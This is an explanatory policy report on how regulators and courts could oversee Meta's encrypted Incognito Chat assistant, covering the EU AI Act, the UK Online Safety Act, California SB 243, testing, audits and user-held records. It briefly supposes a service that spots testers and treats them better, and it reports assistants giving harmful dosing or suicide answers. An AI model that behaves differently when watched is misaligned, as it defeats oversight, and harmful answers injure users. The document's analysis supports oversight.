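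The ethical rules are stricter than for a trial of news headlines, because a wrong answer can injure a child. Researchers should test added protections against the current assistant and never give anyone a version they believe to be worse. Crisis referrals and blocks on lethal information must stay on for everyone. Parents need to know they are in a trial, though not which feature it concerns, and the researchers should tell each of them the correct dose as soon as they finish the task. A doctor independent of the company should see the results at fixed points and be able to stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. The researchers should register the main outcome in advance and have the right to publish the result, because a company has little reason to announce that its safety feature made no difference.

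## What regulators can require

Scripted tests and tiplines can work without Meta's help, but most other methods can't. Only Meta can add a counter to its enclave, show an inspector the system prompt, or let users keep a verifiable copy of an answer. Meta may prefer to do none of these, but an authority could order it to. An authority can't obtain last month's Incognito conversations, even with an order, because nobody has them. It has to ask instead for information about the assistant, for totals, or for records that users keep themselves.

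### What to ask for when the chats are gone

| Requirement | What it would reveal | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, with published results | How a new version answers known questions in each language | None |
| Access for outside testers | How the live service answers, including late in long conversations | None |
| System prompts and classifier thresholds | Deliberate choices, such as an instruction not to mention a regulator | None |
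| Independent audits | Whether the software, prompts and test results match the company's account of them | None if auditors use only code and test data |
| Noisy totals | Sudden rises in harms that are already on the list | Small for each person, but the list could grow |
| Incident reports | Severe cases that somebody noticed | Details about the victim, who may not have agreed |
| Records on the user's phone | What the assistant told one person | High if someone else opens the phone |

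Tests before release are most useful if the authority sets the pass mark. It could also set the sample size and require Meta to disclose its unpublished limits and results for self-harm answers, broken down by language. If 3,000 independent crisis conversations in Portuguese produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate on that test below 0.1%, with about 95% confidence.

A law could forbid companies from closing testers' accounts and require the service to accept prepared conversation histories, so that testers can test long conversations. The test app should use the same kind of anonymous tokens as every other phone, because a special token would let the enclave identify testers and treat them better.

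A published threshold of 0.7 means little on its own, since the same number can be strict for one classifier and lax for another. The company should also have to publish how many harmful answers the classifier lets through at that threshold, and how many harmless ones it blocks, on a fixed set of examples. Publishing everything would help people evade the safeguards, so an inspector could read the more sensitive instructions in confidence and check them against the digest in the public log. Whatever else regulators require, after the episode with WhatsApp's support chatbot it seems worth making companies publish any instruction that stops a bot from telling users about their legal rights.

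The existing audits of Meta's system examined whether anyone could read the messages. An audit for a regulator would need a different brief, including rerunning the company's safety tests and grading a fresh set of answers. The regulator should also choose the auditor, because Meta itself hired the auditor Trail of Bits.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave new powers to the European Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Meta developed both the Meta AI assistant and the Muse Spark model, so the AI Office would normally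 supervise the assistant, rather than 27 national authorities.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the AI Office order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works. The Office's officials can inspect the company's offices, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. They can act on a complaint, so testers who find a dangerous pattern can report it to them. A company that defies a formal order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

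The AI Office can also require a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance. Nobody has tested whether this could force Meta to start storing Incognito conversations. "Retain" most naturally means keeping what one already has, and Meta never has these chats in readable form. The power would clearly cover old system prompts, thresholds, test results and model versions. An inspector who arrives in December could then find out what instructions the assistant had in October.

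However, the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and few of the Act's duties concern false or dangerous answers. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on the developer's intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general assistant probably falls outside it, even if many people ask it about medicines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

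Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. They will normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, or ten if someone has died. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, already have separate duties to test the models, reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. The July amendments did not delay these duties, which would cover Muse Spark if it belongs in that class.

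Neither duty works well if the company doesn't learn of the incident. Suppose ten children need hospital treatment after their parents gave them a wrong dose suggested in Incognito Chat. Seven of the parents never suspect the assistant, two tell only a doctor, and one complains to Meta, which then has one incident to report. A regulator could get more reports by giving hospitals and poison centres a simple form for recording whether the patient or a parent had used an AI assistant, and by sending the answers to the company as well. Even without the patient's name, a report about a rare poisoning in a small town may identify the family, so the form should leave out the place unless investigators need it.

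One of the new bans shows how a law can work when regulators cannot see users' chats. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Incognito Chat handles only text, so the ban hardly affects it. But an authority can apply this test to a provider-blind service, because it only has to reproduce the output itself, not find it in someone's chat. A legislature could write the same rule for systems that provide lethal doses or instructions for suicide.

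### The part of WhatsApp that the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added WhatsApp to that group in January 2026. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) says the designation is based on Channels, which broadcast posts to large audiences, and that private messaging between users remains outside the rules. Meta had to comply by mid-May, when it also announced Incognito Chat.

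The Commission's announcement doesn't mention Meta AI. A private chat with an assistant probably falls outside the platform rules because it reaches no audience, although a regulator could argue that an assistant inside WhatsApp contributes to the risks of the whole service. If somebody posts an assistant's false answer in a Channel, the rules apply to the post. The Act's provisions on yearly audits and data for researchers have the same limit, so they may produce useful information about answers that people broadcast but almost none about answers that stay private.

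The designation may matter more under the AI Act, under which the AI Office also supervises AI systems integrated into a very large platform. If Meta ran its assistant on another company's model, the AI Office could still claim jurisdiction because the assistant is part of WhatsApp.

### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

Whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how it works, not how dangerous it is. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content.

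Incognito Chat can search the web and is part of WhatsApp, so the Act probably covers it at least in part. A separate app with the same model and no web search could fall outside the Act, even if it gave the same answers about suicide. It is unclear how the Act applies when an Incognito Chat user switches web search off, though it would be odd if the user lost legal protection for that conversation.

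On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images Grok had created, but couldn't investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Providers in scope would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. If they didn't, Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

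The department acknowledges that private, one-to-one conversations make harm harder for regulators to find. But its proposals concern illegal content, such as text that encourages suicide. Telling a parent the wrong dose of ibuprofen is usually not illegal, so even the extended Act might not require a company to measure how often its assistant does this.

### The FTC's inquiry and California's SB 243

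In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about how chatbots that act as companions affect children and what the companies do to protect them. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry is not an accusation against any of the seven. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Orders of this kind can also produce evidence about a service whose provider can't see users' chats, because the company still has test results, design documents and internal emails.

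California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) goes further by requiring numerical data from operators of "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many of these referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports, which may not contain personal information about users.

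It is unclear whether the law covers Incognito Chat. The mode keeps no memory between sessions, so Meta could argue that it can't sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. But a user who returns every night might feel that it can, and a court could read "interactions" as the messages within one conversation. If Meta's argument succeeded, the feature that makes harm hardest to observe would also exempt the service from reporting it. WhatsApp's support chatbot seems to be exempt because the law excludes bots used only for customer service.

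If the law does apply, a provider-blind service can meet most of its requirements inside the enclave, which can detect suicidal thoughts and add a helpline number to the answer without Meta knowing. The yearly count of referrals is harder to produce. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that operators will need logging and record-keeping that can accurately count referrals. A log of individual conversations would break Meta's promise to its users, but a running total would be enough. With a cap of ten referrals per person and ε = 1, the noise added for privacy would typically change a total of 40,000 by less than 0.1%.

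A strict lawyer could object that a noisy total isn't "the number of times" the operator issued a referral. The Office of Suicide Prevention could settle this by announcing that it accepts totals with a stated margin of error. Meta would also have to change its own rule against learning anything about a classifier's output.

The first reports are due from July 2027 and cover calendar year 2026. An operator that stores its chats can go back and count, but if Incognito Chat had no counter running in 2026, nobody can reconstruct the figure. A provider-blind service can probably comply, but only for the period after it starts counting.

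The number of referrals will also be a poor measure of safety. Two assistants might each have 10,000 conversations a year in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. If assistant A gives a referral in 9,000 of them and B in only 5,000, A is safer but reports almost twice as many referrals. If B also shows the helpline to 4,000 people who were asking about a sad film, both report 9,000. The law doesn't require operators to publish the number of conversations or users, so readers can't turn the count into a rate.

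According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular third-party audits. The extra count would have helped less than it seems, because conversations the classifier misses are absent from both the count and the referral figure. If B's classifier detects 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations and B gives a referral in all 5,000, its record looks perfect. The audits would have helped more, since an auditor can run prepared crisis conversations and see how many the classifier misses.

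SB 243 also lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A person who says the assistant never offered a helpline will find this hard to prove once the conversation has disappeared. The duties towards children, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break, apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* points out that the law doesn't specify how operators should determine a user's age. A follow-up bill on children's safety, SB 1119, would change the section that contains these duties. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 31 August 2026 and returned it to the Senate.

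### India's traceability rule

Lawmakers have tried before to make an encrypted service produce information it didn't have. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to identify the first person in India who sent a particular message, if a court or the government orders it in connection with certain serious crimes. The service doesn't have to disclose the content of any other message. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court the same year, arguing that it would break end-to-end encryption and undermine privacy.

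A service could comply by storing a fingerprint of every message with the sender's identity. Police who obtained a copy of a rumour could then look up who sent it first. Nobody knows in advance which messages a court will ask about, so the service would have to keep records on everyone, most of whom would never interest the police. The lookup would also be unreliable, because changing one character produces a new fingerprint, and the first person to send a picture on WhatsApp may have copied it from a website.

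An assistant's answers are written by the company's model, so regulators don't need to search for the author of a harmful one. A rule copied from India's would instead identify the person who asked the question. A more useful rule would trace the answer to the version of the software that produced it. The enclave could attach digests of the model and system prompt to each answer, so that an investigator with a copy of the answer could test the same version. The digests would contain no information about the user.

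Christakis and Swire examine whether the dispute over chatbots is new or the old one about encrypted messages. In messaging, governments want access to what two people write to each other. With chatbots, they would be asking a company to remain able to read conversations with its own product. Both cases raise the same question of whether the benefit to investigators justifies the loss of privacy and security for everyone else. Meta's position has varied across its services. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people had used it.

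### What a company can know without reading chats

Many lawsuits over chatbots depend on what the company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire argue that a provider-blind service changes this, because the company keeps no record of what users discussed, so nobody can later show that it knew. Ordinary chatbots, they say, create a bad incentive, because the more carefully a company watches for danger, the more evidence it creates against itself. In their view, accountability has to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its classifiers look for and what its model refuses.

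Critics can point to cases that would have been much harder to bring without saved chats. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They quote the conversations at length in their complaint and allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. Saved conversations are also central evidence in the Nelson case, which concerns a young man who had asked ChatGPT about drugs before a fatal overdose. With Incognito Chat, OpenAI's flags would not have existed, and the Raines would have found no conversations and might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

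Saved chats can also help prevent harm to others. Families of victims of the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are suing OpenAI, which critics fault for not warning the police. Meta can't give such a warning about an Incognito user. Christakis and Swire expect companies with provider-blind services to report fewer police referrals, but such a drop wouldn't mean that fewer users were dangerous.

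Defenders of such assistants answer that confidentiality also protects people. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* argues that Meta was right to limit what it can know, earn money from and later hand over, even though this makes it harder for staff to review conversations. A promise not to look at conversations is weaker protection, because a court can still order a company to produce those it has stored. OpenAI, for example, keeps even its "temporary" chats for up to 30 days.

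The defenders are also right that most users are not suspected of anything. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning violence, and a monitoring system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff would have to look at the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people to find the 90. Some people accept both arguments. eWeek reports that the security expert Alan Woodward thinks questions to an AI should remain private, but also sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for the answers.

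Meta can learn about a dangerous fault without reading encrypted chats, through its own tests, user reports, published studies and employees. Encryption therefore hides less from a company than the phrase "no knowledge, no liability", used by Christakis and Swire, suggests. Employees, for example, can warn about a fault without anyone reading a chat. When the FTC began its inquiry, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak referred to reports that staff at some companies might have warned that chatbots did too little to protect young users.

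A regulator can also make a company aware of a fault by notifying it. If the regulator sends Meta a letter in October with test results showing that 3% of answers about a medicine recommend an overdose, Meta can't claim in December that it was unaware of the fault. The regulator should keep proof of the letter's date and publish the letter once Meta has had time to fix the problem, so that later victims can use it in court.

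Encryption does prevent Meta from knowing about individual users. A claim that Meta sold a product it knew to be dangerous could still succeed, but almost certainly not a claim that it ignored the warning signs in one person's messages. Some laws don't require knowledge. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable even for defects they didn't know about. A court can presume a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence at its disposal. Such evidence would include test results and old prompts, but not chats that Meta never had. How far the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot is unsettled.

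### Records that only the user keeps

A record on the user's phone could give a victim evidence without giving the company a copy. Christakis and Swire note that users could presumably save their sessions on their own devices. To be useful in court, a saved conversation would need the digests of the software that generated the answers and a seal from the enclave, such as the message franking that platforms can use to verify reported messages.

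The seals would also have to link the messages. Otherwise someone could show a judge one terrible answer and leave out ten earlier ones that urged them to call a helpline. If each seal included a fingerprint of the exchange before it, the judge could see that an exchange was missing, but not what it contained. Before sealing a new exchange, the enclave would have to check the seal on each earlier answer in the history the phone resends, because it stores nothing between exchanges and a modified phone could send an invented history.

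A single record doesn't show whether the assistant made an unlucky mistake or gives the same answer to everyone. An expert could find out by running the saved conversation 200 times on the same version of the model. This only works if the company keeps old versions, so a regulator that requires user-held records should also require the company to retain each version for as long as people can sue.

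This arrangement would suit an adult who notices the harm, still has the phone and wants to complain. It would help much less if the person had never switched the feature on. Turning it on by default would produce more evidence, but it would also create a record that a violent partner, a border guard or the other side in a divorce could use. A court can order the user to hand over a saved conversation, just as it can order a company to. The app could ask at the start of each session whether to keep a copy, but many people would refuse because they don't expect to be harmed.

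### Children and people who have died

Someone has to decide who may open the record of a child's chats. Parents have good reason to want access if a nine-year-old is talking to a chatbot about self-harm. But a 15-year-old may be asking how to report abuse by a parent, and would be in danger if that parent could read the answer. Meta could bar children from Incognito Chat, but some would lie about their age.

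After a death, the family may be unable to get even a well-designed record. The Raines could read their son's conversations because they got into his phone. Other families don't know the passcode, or the police return the phone weeks later, after the three-day copy suggested for reporting mistakes would have expired. Keeping copies for 90 days would help these families, but it would also give a violent partner more time to find the copies.

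One compromise is a sealed copy of the conversation that opens only with two keys. A person the user has chosen would hold one, and a public body such as a coroner's office would hold the other and release it only after a death. Meta would have no key. For a child, the public body could also release its key if a court found that the child was in serious danger. The main drawback is that some people will not write honestly about suicide if they know their family may read it later, and they may be the ones who most need a helpline number.

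The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 has provisions on the information internet service providers must give to investigations into children's deaths, according to Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026). Such a duty can make a company search its records quickly and stop it from deleting them, but the company can't hand over a conversation that existed only in an enclave and on a child's screen.

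If no copy of the conversation exists, the family's evidence has to come from testing the assistant. Investigators may know from a search history or a note what the person was worried about. They could put similar questions to the version in use that week, and perhaps find that 30 of 200 answers named a lethal amount. This would show that the assistant was dangerous, but not that it gave such an answer to the person who died. Legislators could let this evidence shift the burden of proof to the company if the company had offered users no way to keep a record.
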